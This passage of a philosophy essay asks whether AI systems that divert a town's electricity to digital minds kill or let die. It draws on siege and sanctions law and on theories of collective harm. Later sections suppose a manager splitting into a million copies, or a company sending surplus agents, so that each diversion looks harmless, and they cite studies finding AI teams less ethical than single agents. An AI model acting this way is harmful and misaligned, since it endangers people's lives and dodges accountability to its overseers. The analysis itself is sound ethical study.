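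The effect of data centres on national electricity prices is less clear. The average American household price rose by about 5% in 2025, to a little over 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, and government forecasters expected about 18 cents in 2026. Data centres caused only part of this rise. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. So new demand can lower bills when there is spare capacity, but it can raise them when supply can't keep up, as in the PJM auctions.

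These increases are much smaller than the 60% rise in the town, and most Americans can pay them. Many states also restrict utilities from disconnecting people in dangerous weather, which keeps people from dying because they couldn't pay a bill. PJM has also capped its auction price. In December 2025 the cap held the price for 2027–28 to $333.44, instead of about $530. But the auction fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of PJM's reliability target. A cap limits the price but doesn't produce more electricity, so in a severe shortage someone would still have to decide whose power to cut.

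### Where the bidders got their money

If the firms had stolen money from the residents and used it to outbid them, it would be natural to say the firms had killed those who froze, because the residents owned that money and needed it to keep warm. Stealing the money from strangers would be different, because it would wrong the strangers but wouldn't make the electricity the residents' own. Still, the residents could fairly complain that they had lost to bids the firms had no right to make.

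Endörfer gives a less obvious example of tainted wealth. A court grants the drug company a right to pollute the river because the judge is the chief executive's cousin, and the villagers then pay $501 to keep their water clean. The payment is voluntary in a thin sense, but the company had no just claim to what it sold. Money from an AI-run economy might have a similar history. In one of Carvalho's scenarios, competing governments give AI companies separate, more favourable laws, which helps the companies absorb much of the rest of the economy. A company that grew rich this way could not defend its bids simply by saying it had earned the money in a fair market. In Bengal, too, the government had created much of the money that drove up the price of rice, so labourers lost part of the value of their wages without being consulted.

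The residents might also have supplied the money themselves. Nozick imagined basketball fans who each willingly pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain becomes very rich, and Nozick asks how anyone could object, since the fans chose freely to pay him. If the residents had spent their savings on digital companions, the firms could make the same argument. But buying a companion isn't agreeing to go without heat, and the town's children didn't buy anything.

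The matter isn't settled even if the rival bidders made their money honestly. Endörfer argues that we shouldn't accept any assignment of property rights as just if it lets people end up severely harmed, unless some further argument outweighs the harm. Nozick's own condition limits what an owner may charge for the last water hole in a desert, however honestly he acquired it. The same limit would apply to the town's last remaining electricity seller, regardless of how the rival bidders made their money.

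A tax could protect the residents without an inquiry into anyone's past. If the plant produces only the 20 megawatts the town needs, its revenue rises from $1 million to $1.6 million a month, and the extra $600,000 is exactly what the residents lack. The two amounts match at any price, because both equal the cost of 20 megawatts minus $1 million. A government that taxed the whole increase and gave the money to the residents could therefore keep them all alive, however high the firms bid. But the firms would then get none of the plant's electricity, and any existing digital minds that depended on it would stop running.

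## Sieges, blockades and sanctions

Firms that outbid the town for electricity leave the residents free to buy from someone else, cut firewood or move away, but a besieging army prevents all three. People have argued since ancient times about who is to blame when a besieged city starves, and critics of economic sanctions have revived much the same argument.

### Three ways of cutting off supply

Suppose the town's contract with the utility runs out in November, and the utility *refuses to sell* the town any more power because digital minds can use it. Nobody else has any to sell, snow has closed the roads, and the residents die.

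Now suppose a hydroelectric company up the valley offers to supply the town, but the utility's machines occupy the pass and turn back the crews sent to build the line. The utility has *stopped another seller*. Or suppose the residents don't need a seller, because they have woods to cut and an open road to the coast, but the machines stop anyone from going past the last house. The utility has *shut people in*.

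All 10,000 residents die in each story, yet the utility seems to act worse from one to the next. Many people would say that the utility let the residents die when it refused to sell. Hardly anyone would say that if it shut them in, just as hardly anyone would say that a man who locks a guest in his cellar merely fails to feed him. Stopping other sellers seems closer to shutting the residents in than to refusing to sell, but people disagree about it more, as they do about blockades.

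Barry's test for giving rise to cost, in which we imagine the agent gone, explains part of this. Without the utility, the residents would still have died in the first story, but in the others they would have bought hydroelectric power or walked to the coast. The test doesn't distinguish stopping other sellers from shutting people in, however, and neither does Quinn's test or McMahan's rule. Quinn would say the utility kills whenever it sends out the machines. McMahan's rule implies the same, because the utility provided neither the hydroelectric power nor the woods. Barry and Øverland might say the utility only enables the deaths in both stories, since the cold still kills the residents, but that seems too mild a verdict on the cellar.

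Woollard's account explains these cases better. A utility that refuses to sell keeps its own power. When it turns back the crews, it interferes with what belongs to another company, which wants to use it to protect the town. When it shuts the residents in, it controls where their bodies may go, and she regards our bodies as the clearest example of what belongs to us. We seem to become surer that the utility is killing when it interferes with something that more clearly belongs to the victims. This explains why we are surer that shutting people in is killing, but it doesn't show that it is a worse killing than stopping other sellers.

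### Who starves a besieged city

The political philosopher Michael Walzer writes in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers in a besieged city get food first, so civilians are the first to die. The attackers expect the sight of dead civilians to make the city's leaders surrender, so the deaths are a means to victory rather than a side effect. Yet the laws of war allowed sieges for most of history.

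The historian Josephus reports that during the Roman siege of Jerusalem, the commander Titus called God to witness that the deaths were not his doing. Titus blamed the leaders who refused to surrender, and one might also blame the inhabitants who supported them. Walzer accepts part of this defence. If the inhabitants agree to be defended, their leaders do not wrong them by fighting on. An army that has offered terms may storm the walls, and it isn't to blame for civilians who die incidentally in the fighting. But refusing to surrender doesn't make civilians into targets, so it doesn't entitle the army to starve them.

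Lawyers traditionally held that a commander is responsible for people he has driven into a city, but not for people who already lived there. Machiavelli gives an example of the first kind, in which Alexander the Great drove the people of neighbouring towns into Leucadia so that they would use up its food. Walzer asks why locking people in should be morally different from driving them in.

An American court at Nuremberg faced this question after the Second World War, when it tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb. German forces had cut off Leningrad in September 1941, with about three million people inside. Von Leeb's army had orders to fire artillery at civilians who tried to escape through its lines, partly to spare the infantry from shooting them at close range. More than a million civilians died of hunger and disease. The court acquitted von Leeb on the charge concerning these orders, because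 the law at the time let a besieger drive civilians back to hasten a surrender. The judges added that they might wish the law were different.

Walzer imagines von Leeb instead capturing the refugees, locking them up without food, and telling the city he would starve them until it surrendered. The judges would surely have held him responsible for their deaths, and Walzer can't see how besieging a city is different. He therefore requires besiegers to let civilians leave. He cites a Talmudic rule, recorded by Maimonides in the twelfth century, that an army may surround a city on only three sides. Walzer thinks an army that offers free exit is no longer responsible for the deaths of civilians who choose to stay.

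An army that leaves a way out still stops other people from selling food to the city, but it no longer shuts anyone in. Walzer's argument therefore implies that a besieger is responsible because it shuts people in. But he may expect too much of the offer to let civilians leave. Some people stay because they are too ill to walk, and he admits that the defenders will not release civilians whose work their army needs. In *IHL and the challenge of maintaining food security in armed conflict* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that both sides must let civilians leave and still have duties towards those who remain. By that standard, a utility that sent buses before cutting off the town would still have to keep the hospital running for patients who couldn't board.

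The population of a whole country can't evacuate. During the First World War, Britain's naval blockade of Germany led to about half a million civilian deaths, mostly because malnutrition made diseases such as influenza and typhus more deadly. The official British history claimed that Britain had aimed only at the German armed forces, and that the German government had put civilians in the way by making them bear the shortage. Walzer replies that the army had always got food before civilians did, so Britain could reach the soldiers only by starving the civilians first. A soldier may not kill civilians simply because they stand between him and the enemy. Walzer concludes that such a blockade is permissible only if civilians get adequate provisions.

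### The law on starving civilians

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 did little to restrict sieges. Armies had to let essential food through only for children under fifteen, expectant mothers and maternity cases, and could refuse even that if they had serious reason to think it would help the enemy. The main change came in 1977 with Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. Dinstein (2016) explains in *Specific methods of warfare* that the article also forbids attacking, destroying, removing or disabling things civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking-water works, for the purpose of denying people their use. The ICRC lists exceptions, including food that only soldiers eat. D'Alessandra and Gillett (2019) find that the ban on intentionally starving civilians now applies in civil wars too.

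Article 54 is clearer about removing supplies than about keeping them out. If the town were at war with the utility's owners, removing the pumps to deny people water would plainly break the rule, but turning back the hydroelectric company's crews would be more debatable.

The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a guide to the law of naval war written by legal and naval experts rather than a treaty, prohibits blockades whose sole purpose is to starve civilians, as well as those that can be expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. If civilians run short of food, the blockading side must let supplies through, though it may search the ships and require neutral supervision. Few governments would admit that starving civilians was their only purpose, so the duty to let food through probably protects more people than the ban on blockades with that purpose.

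The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, made it a war crime to intentionally use starvation of civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of things they need to survive, including by wilfully blocking relief. In 2019 the court's members extended the crime to civil wars, for countries that ratify the change. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone died, so judges can convict a besieger without deciding whether he killed people or let them die.

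Lawyers disagree about what a commander must intend to be guilty of the war crime of starving civilians. On a narrow reading, he commits the crime only if he uses civilians' suffering as a weapon. He could then starve a whole city and argue that his target was the soldiers in it, a defence the ICRC rejects. On a broader reading, he commits the crime if he deprives civilians of food knowing that they will starve. Dannenbaum, in *Criminalizing Starvation in an Age of Mass Deprivation in War*, argues that the crime lies mainly in the act of deprivation, not in its outcome.

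In *Siege Starvation* (2022), Dannenbaum asks why starving civilians should be a separate crime from other attacks on them. He thinks the slowness of starvation is central to the wrong, whereas some lawyers are lenient towards sieges because slow starvation leaves time to avoid or reduce the harm. As in torture, the body's needs gradually overwhelm a person's ability to prioritise what she cares about most, including her political commitments and the people she loves. Dannenbaum calls this "societal torture". A slow diversion could do the same to the town's residents, even if nobody wanted anything from them. It would also give the manager more chances to stop. The World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025) points out that starvation unfolds over months, while information about it is available. A manager that cut the supply a little each month would know more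 about the consequences with every cut.

Courts have rarely applied the war crime of starvation, and the best-known charges concern Gaza. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli defence minister, Yoav Gallant, announced a "complete siege" of the territory of about 2.2 million people (Elver 2024, *Food as a Weapon of War*). Israel stopped selling electricity to Gaza and kept out fuel for Gaza's own power station. Most people couldn't leave, because Israel had closed its crossings and Egypt let few people through. The siege combined refusing to sell, stopping others from selling, and shutting people in.

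In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Gallant and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men had knowingly deprived civilians of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity, and that the deaths of civilians, including children, from malnutrition and dehydration amounted to murder. Israel denies the accusations and disputes the court's jurisdiction, and as of late 2026 the case does not appear to have reached trial. In August 2025 a UN-backed hunger monitor formally found famine in Gaza, a finding Swart discusses in *Starvation Has Long Been a War Crime*. That October the International Court of Justice advised that Israel must respect the ban on starving civilians.

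If the murder charge succeeds, it will show that cutting off supplies can legally be murder even when the victims die of hunger and thirst. But the charge concerns the siege as a whole, so it wouldn't show that refusing to sell electricity alone is murder.

In *Al-Bassiouni v. Prime Minister* (2008), Israel's Supreme Court let the government reduce fuel and electricity supplies to Gaza. But it held that Israel had to keep meeting Gaza's vital humanitarian needs, partly because years of Israeli control had left the territory almost completely dependent on Israeli electricity. The court's point about dependence resembles Kamm's argument about created needs.

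### Sanctions as siege or refusal to trade

The philosopher Joy Gordon compared economic sanctions to sieges in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), while the United Nations still had broad sanctions on Iraq. Both pressure a country's rulers by depriving its whole population, and both hurt the weakest first, while soldiers and officials look after themselves. Defenders of sanctions reply that a country that imposes them is only refusing to trade, and that nobody has a duty to do business with a dictator. Leif Wenar argues in *Blood Oil* (2016) that buying oil from a dictator amounts to buying goods stolen from his people.

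The defenders' description fits some sanctions much better than others. When a government forbids its own companies to trade, it restricts goods that belong to them, but we can still say the country is refusing to sell if we treat it as a single agent. We can't say this when the government also threatens to punish foreign companies, as the United States sometimes does. The embargo on Iraq went further, because warships stopped and searched cargoes. In a preface from 2006, Walzer counts that embargo as a use of force, though he thinks force short of war is easier to justify than war. He adds that it should have been possible to design sanctions that did less damage to supplies of food and medicine.

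Some sanctions take away what a country already has. In 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's money. If that money belonged to the Afghan people in Woollard's sense, and some of them died because their country couldn't spend it on food, her account suggests that the freeze did them harm rather than allowing it.

Even broad sanctions rarely stop people from leaving, a difference from sieges that matters to Walzer. Millions of Venezuelans, for example, left while their country was under sanctions. Sanctions also don't forbid anyone to grow food, though they can make fertiliser and spare parts hard to get. Gordon's comparison is therefore most convincing for an embargo like the one on Iraq, which stopped nearly all other sellers, and least convincing for a boycott by one country among many.

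### How many people sanctions kill

The most widely cited estimate of deaths from sanctions comes from Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot's *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (2025), published in *The Lancet Global Health*. They compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 during periods with and without sanctions, adjusting for income, schooling, war and other differences. They gave more weight to periods without sanctions that resembled periods with sanctions. They estimated that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with an uncertainty range of 368,000 to 761,000. That is similar to some estimates of all deaths from war, including civilian deaths.

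Sanctions raised mortality by about 9% among children under five and by about 2% among people aged 60 to 80. The effect on infants grew from about 6% in the first three years of economic sanctions to more than 10% after seven. Countries might attract sanctions because conditions there are already getting worse, but Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths before sanctions began. They also used votes in the UN General Assembly to predict which countries would face sanctions, assuming that a country's foreign policy doesn't directly affect its people's health. That assumption is open to doubt, since a government that votes against the West may also manage its economy badly. The results mostly held when the researchers adjusted for economic policy.

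The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, funded the study, and Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation about Venezuela. These interests are a reason to look for independent support for the figures, although they don't show that the figures are wrong.

Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023), in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, reviewed 27 studies, of which 21 consistently found harm. Almost all had serious weaknesses, mainly because wars and political crises often accompany sanctions and their effects are hard to separate. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (2026), Reza Majdzadeh notes that life expectancy in Iran shows no clear break when sanctions changed, although the country has faced some of the longest and most extensive sanctions. He thinks the harm may be delayed or diluted, and may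 appear first as medicine shortages and interrupted treatment.

Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from UN sanctions, though they couldn't rule out a large one. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier found in 2021 that UN sanctions shortened lives by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average. UN sanctions bind nearly every possible seller, so if the comparison with sieges were a good guide to deaths, we might expect them to be the deadliest sanctions. But many recent ones target weapons or particular people and don't restrict most trade.

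How many deaths sanctions caused in Venezuela depends on what would have happened without them. In 2019 Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs blamed American sanctions for more than 40,000 deaths there. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* replied that conditions had been getting worse before the sanctions they studied began. Other economists have since argued that the economy would have shrunk even faster without sanctions. Rodríguez (2026) answers in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* that their projections imply a 98% fall in national output, which would have left Venezuela far poorer than any country on record. That is a good reason to reject the projections, but it doesn't establish how many people the sanctions killed.

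The figures for Iraq appear to have been falsified. Many people believed that sanctions had killed half a million children. When an interviewer put that number to Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, in 1996, she replied that "the price is worth it". A survey in 1999 suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country, and in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990* Dyson (2006) still thought that deaths had risen sharply. He changed his mind after two other surveys showed no sharp increase, as he reported in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009). The LSE (2017) later summarised his research with Valeria Cetorelli as showing that Saddam Hussein's government had committed a "masterful fraud" to get the sanctions lifted.

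The sanctions were still a serious danger to Iraqis. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) notes that Iraq imported about 70% of its food and that the government quickly started rationing. If rationing kept children alive, the countries that imposed the sanctions did not kill those children, but they deserve no credit for the children's survival.

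The Iraqi government gained by exaggerating deaths from sanctions, whereas AIs running an economy that had cut people off from resources would have a reason to hide the deaths. Outside observers would need their own way of counting them.

### When an AI-run economy cuts people off

An AI-run economy that stopped trading with humans would be refusing to sell, which on most accounts is letting people die, as long as it owned the goods and the people had no special claim to them. Humans might survive by trading with one another if they still had land, tools and the skills to use them.

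Suppose the economy then buys the last farms and power plants that serve humans, without force and from willing sellers, and converts them to serve digital minds. Because it now owns them, Woollard's account seems to imply that it only lets the humans die. But if the jumper's enemy bought the net from the fire brigade while the man was in mid-air, and then took it away, the purchase would hardly show that he hadn't killed the man. Woollard could answer that the fire brigade had already committed the net to the falling man, so it couldn't sell it free of his claim. That answer covers people who had already paid for next winter's electricity, but not people who had merely expected to buy some. The second group could still complain that they would have had other sellers if the economy had left the market alone. Buying up the last suppliers therefore seems worse than refusing to sell, but less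 clearly a killing than turning back the crews by force.

Fencing people off from land they already farm would be killing on both McMahan's rule and Woollard's account, at least if the land is theirs. A fence around empty land that they could farm is harder to judge. If the economy owns the land, the fence can be described as a refusal to share its own property. But once a single owner holds nearly all the land, fencing people out also confines them, and Nozick's condition would limit the owner's right to keep them out.

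Walzer's rule suggests that before the economy stops supplying people, it should offer them a way out, such as land, seed and enough time to bring in a harvest. If it had already taken all the usable land, it could not offer one. Humans would then be like the German civilians under blockade, and the economy would have to keep providing for them.

A besieger benefits from civilians' suffering, while a manager that diverts electricity usually wants only the electricity. The manager would get as much electricity if every resident escaped, so it doesn't use their deaths as a means. On the narrow reading of the Rome Statute, such a diversion wouldn't be the crime of starvation even in wartime. It could still be killing, as it is when Foot's merchants sell oil they know is poisonous.

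The manager also has less excuse than a besieger for trapping people. A besieger can say that letting civilians out would make the city's food last longer and spoil his plan, but the manager loses nothing if the residents leave. Walzer thinks even soldiers who don't aim at civilians must accept some risk to protect them. His example is a British-backed raid on a heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Officials sent commandos instead of bombers because bombing was more likely to injure civilians, and 34 men died in the first attempt. Waiting a few years to create more digital minds would be a small sacrifice by comparison, and it would give the residents time to prepare to live without the power. The delay would be harder to justify if existing digital minds needed the power to survive.

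It might be little comfort to the residents that the manager doesn't want to hurt them. A city can usually end a siege by surrendering, because the besieger wants something from it, but the residents have nothing to surrender except the electricity they need to stay alive.

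## Many small diversions by many agents

Suppose a million AI agents can draw on the town's power supply, and each diverts 20 watts, about what two LED bulbs use, to a task of its own. Together they take all 20 megawatts, and the 10,000 residents die, though nobody decided to cut off the town. If only one agent had diverted power, each resident would have lost two thousandths of a watt out of 2,000, and nobody would have noticed.

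Each agent can say that its own diversion made no difference. If this excuse works for one agent, it works for all of them, and 10,000 people have died without anyone killing them. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say either that each agent kills or that the agents kill only as a group.

To set other questions aside, assume that the residents own the power, so that a single agent who took all of it would, on most accounts, be killing them. The agents take it directly, without bidding up its price, and sharing a grid doesn't make them a single provider. Assume also that the town's pumps and heaters all fail when the 250,000th agent diverts power.

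### Parfit's harmless torturers

Derek Parfit invented the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each attached to an instrument that causes pain. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every instrument. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought the torturers act as wrongly as before. If we can't appeal to the effects of what each one does, he wrote, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do" (quoted in the New Statesman).

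On this view, an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The diversions seem to form such a set, so each agent would be acting wrongly.

It is hard to say which acts belong to the set. Björn Petersson points out that something other than the size of an act's contribution must decide this. He says the acts may belong together either because of how they relate to one another or because each has some other causal relation to the harm. The acts of a million agents could be related through a common plan, but if the agents know nothing of each other, they have only the grid in common.

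Parfit himself answered that the people who together do harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If all the agents divert, 750,001 of them would have had to hold back to keep the pumps running. But any 750,001 would have been enough, so his condition doesn't determine which agents belong to the group and which are innocent.

Parfit had accused other philosophers of making a mistake by ignoring the effects of what people together do. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine", as he had come to think that consequentialists never need to appeal to such effects. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that assessing the probability of harm works better than Parfit's approach when an act has imperceptible effects on many people.

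### Expected deaths

Kagan (2011) develops the argument from probability in *Do I Make a Difference?*. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25, so that only one purchase in 25 triggers another order. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 more chickens suffer. On average that is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement every time.

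The same reasoning applies to the pumps. An agent tips the balance only if exactly 249,999 others divert. Suppose it has no idea how many will, so that every number from 0 to 999,999 is equally likely. Then it has one chance in a million of causing 10,000 deaths:

1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.01 expected deaths.

Dividing 10,000 deaths among a million agents gives the same figure, which isn't negligible. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driver would have to cover roughly 800,000 miles to run an equal risk.

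Under Kagan's argument, a small act is wrong only if the acts together do more harm than good. Twenty watts runs 1.2 digital minds, so each agent trades a hundredth of a resident's life for 1.2 minds. That is 120 minds per resident, the same rate as when a single manager diverts everything. A total utilitarian who approves of the whole diversion will approve of each part. Kagan's argument stops the agents from escaping blame by acting in small steps, but only if the whole diversion is wrong.

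It also doesn't show that any of them kills. If exactly 250,000 agents divert, each of them could have saved the whole town by holding back. If one more diverts, no single agent could have saved it that way. So if killing someone required making a difference to whether they die, all 250,000 agents would be killers in the first case, but nobody would be in the second. The assassin Sassan kills Victor even though Baxter was ready to shoot him, which suggests that killing doesn't require making a difference.

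Kagan also argues that every case of this kind must contain an act that makes a difference. One of the torturers' victims would say he is not in pain when the switch is at zero and that he is when it is at a thousand. His answer must change somewhere in between, so at least one turn changes how he feels. In a reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky objects to this argument, partly because there may be no precise fact about which acts make the outcome worse. Howard Nye thinks that reasoning from expected consequences can handle such imprecision. The dispute mostly does not arise in the town case, because death has a sharper boundary than pain.

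### When the agents know more

The figure of 0.01 depends on the agent's ignorance. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that we usually know too much to treat every number as equally likely. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Kagan's reasoning implies that buying a shirt leads Richard to print one more on average, but the average increase is almost zero because sales never come near 18,000.

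The table shows how much the agent's knowledge changes the result in the town.

| What the agent knows about the other agents | Chance of tipping the balance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 999,999 may divert | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Between 249,000 and 250,999 will divert | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Between 400,000 and 599,999 will divert | None | 0 |
| Each has an independent 25% chance of diverting | About 1 in 1,100 | About 9 |
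| Each has an independent 26% chance of diverting | Less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | Practically 0 |

The first three rows treat every number in the range as equally likely. In the last two, the total almost always falls within about a thousand of its average. When that average rises from 250,000 to 260,000, the pumps almost certainly fail whether or not the agent diverts anything. A narrow spread can therefore make a diversion far worse than Kagan's average or make it harmless, depending on how close the likely totals are to the point at which the pumps fail.

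The effect of slack in the system also depends on what the agents know. Suppose a reserve generator adds 2 megawatts, so that the pumps fail after 350,000 diversions instead of 250,000. An agent that considers every number of diversions equally likely still has one chance in a million of making the pumps fail. The reserve makes an agent's diversion safe only if the agent knows that the total will stay below 350,000. Budolfson likewise thinks the reliability of such buffers matters more than their size.

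His objection is weaker when a supply fails a little at a time. Suppose the pumps keep running, but one resident dies for every 2 kilowatts the town loses. Every hundredth diversion then kills someone, so each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a death, which is again 0.01 expected deaths. This figure stays the same even if the agent can predict the total number of diversions to within a few hundred.

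Kagan accepts that the objection to acting disappears when an agent is certain that its act will do no harm. If a shopper knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, buying the 67th does no harm, and a consequentialist has no reason to condemn it. An AI agent with access to the grid's records might often have such knowledge. If it saw that 600,000 others had diverted power, a consequentialist would have no objection to it taking its own 20 watts. A company that needed 250,000 diversions could send a million agents so that each had this excuse. Budolfson makes a similar point about factory farmers, who could deliberately add waste to their supply chains so that no single purchase mattered.

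In a separate paper, Budolfson argues that existing deontological theories have trouble with these cases too. He suggests that our reasons against an act depend partly on how essential harm is to it. Pain is essential to what the torturers' buttons do. An agent running a digital mind needs electricity and would do just as well if the town had plenty to spare, so on this view the diversions might be only mildly wrong.

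In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky gives a different explanation of why individual choices matter, which is that a person can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. While it is still open whether enough agents will hold back, each one that does so helps keep the pumps running. This explains why an agent should hold back even when its chance of changing the outcome is tiny, but it doesn't settle whether agents that divert resources are killing.

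### Harm that would have happened anyway

Barry and Øverland discuss people who contribute to a harm that would have happened without them, using an example that Polkamp (2019) sets out in *Individual contributions to collective harm*. Robinson lives on an island in a lake. Tom and fifty others each shovel a load of garden waste into the water, which floods the island and drowns Robinson. Forty loads would have been enough. If they take turns, the first forty people kill Robinson and the other eleven contribute nothing. If they all shovel at once, each load helps to raise the water, so each person probably contributes. Barry and Øverland think Tom has a reason not to shovel because he might be one of those who bring about the death.

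If a million agents divert one after another in random order, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being among the 250,000 that stop the pumps. The chance stays at 1 in 4 even if every agent knows that all the others will divert, when Kagan's chance of making a difference is zero. The first 250,000 would share responsibility for the deaths, and the rest would have come too late, perhaps by milliseconds. (Barry and Øverland would probably say that the first 250,000 enable the deaths.)

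Polkamp doubts that causation is enough to explain why each agent should hold back. An agent that knows it will act too late to help cause the harm has no causal reason to hold back, although we may still think it ought to. In very large groups, each contribution may be so small that almost any benefit outweighs it. She gives the example of Mary, who drives her SUV for fun and perhaps makes a distant drought hotter by an imperceptible fraction of a degree. Even if a set of people acts wrongly, it doesn't follow that each member does. She suspects an account based on something other than causation would do better.

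Barry answers in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* with the case of Sally, who dies after ten people independently dump waste in a river. Any five loads would have killed her. None of the ten can refuse to pay compensation on the ground that there were more polluters than necessary. We could also use force against each of them to save her, which we may not do to innocent bystanders. Barry agrees that a group can act wrongly without each member acting wrongly, but he thinks these judgements are hard to explain unless each polluter did. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* considers a harder case and suggests that someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of many people might sometimes be liable to be killed in their defence.

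Barry's reply seems right about compensation and force, and it gives the best answer to the agents' excuse. The agents that stopped the pumps together killed the residents, and each took part even though none individually made a difference. Katz similarly argues that a purchase can help cause a harm that would have happened without it.

Taking part in this way may be easier to justify than killing alone. Barry thinks that Susan, one of the ten, may dump her waste to save two other people if she knows that Sally will die anyway, but not if her own load is needed to kill Sally. If Sally will die anyway, Susan's load leaves her no worse off. So an agent that knew the pumps were bound to fail could perhaps use its 20 watts to keep an existing digital mind alive. But if all million agents reasoned this way, each would be relying on the others to make its own act harmless, and the people in the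 town would die from a million acts that each seemed permissible. Susan's justification seems sound only for an agent that can't influence what the others do.

### Whether lettings die can add up to a killing

Now suppose the agents own the power instead of the residents. Each of the million agents has been giving the town 20 watts from its own small generator, and then they all stop. On McMahan's rule, each agent lets die because it only withdraws its own aid, and their combined action looks like letting die too. Similarly, if a thousand people stand on a river bank and none of them throws a rope to a drowning swimmer, they have let him drown rather than killed him.

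Holly Lawford-Smith argues that an unorganised crowd can't even fail to help, because it can't act intentionally. Barry replies that if each member could have prevented a famine by giving a little, it makes sense to say that the crowd could have prevented it and didn't. The same seems true of the million agents.

But a group can sometimes do what none of its members does. Suppose a million machines each park on land they own around the town. The residents could walk around any one of them, but together the machines form an unbroken ring, and the residents starve inside it. No single machine traps anybody, yet the group has shut people in, which seems to be killing. So even when no member kills, we still have to ask whether the group does.

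If the residents do own the power, small thefts add up in much the same way. Each agent steals about $26 worth of electricity a year, but a million of them together take the power that was keeping the residents alive.

Bennett's test already depended too much on the options in one manager's control panel, and its results are stranger for groups. If each agent can only divert or refrain, about 500,000 agents divert in nearly all the possible combinations of choices, which is enough to stop the pumps. The test therefore implies that a group that stops the pumps only allows the deaths. If each agent has ten options and only one is to divert, about 100,000 agents divert in nearly all the combinations, which is too few to stop the pumps. A group that stopped them would then count as doing harm.

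### Copies of one model

The million agents might all be copies of one model with the same instructions. A copy that diverts power can then be almost certain that the others will too, so its own 20 watts won't change the outcome, and Kagan's calculation assigns it practically no expected deaths. Each copy's excuse gets stronger the more alike the copies are. But if the model had followed a policy of leaving the power alone, 10,000 people would have lived. It makes more sense to judge the policy, which leads to 10,000 deaths, than to judge one copy's use of it.

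On this view, the copies count as a single agent when we decide who killed the residents. A man who pushes someone off a cliff with both hands can't excuse himself by saying that one hand would have been enough. If the copies counted separately, a manager that wanted the town's power could avoid being a killer by splitting itself into a million copies that each take 20 watts.

Real copies don't always behave as one, because their behavior depends on what they are told. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which service to use. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number, while in others each agent received a different one. With two of the models tested, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity.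 *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that a shared warning led similar agents to make the same poor choice. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did.

Sharing a model is not enough to make copies one agent. If a company gives a million copies the same instruction and they all divert resources, the company's decision largely settles what happens, much as if it had told one manager to open the breaker. Copies that have spent years working for different users, with separate memories and goals, are more like doctors who attended the same medical school, whom we wouldn't treat as one person even if they tended to make the same mistakes.

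### How teams of AI agents behave

Even copies that want to keep the residents alive might each assume that protecting the town is someone else's job. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diffusion of responsibility could explain the difference in ethical behavior.

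In the main experiment, AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to meet the first target brings the average cost to $1,445. Either one agent did the whole job, or nine copies of the same model shared it, with one as project manager and eight as programmers.

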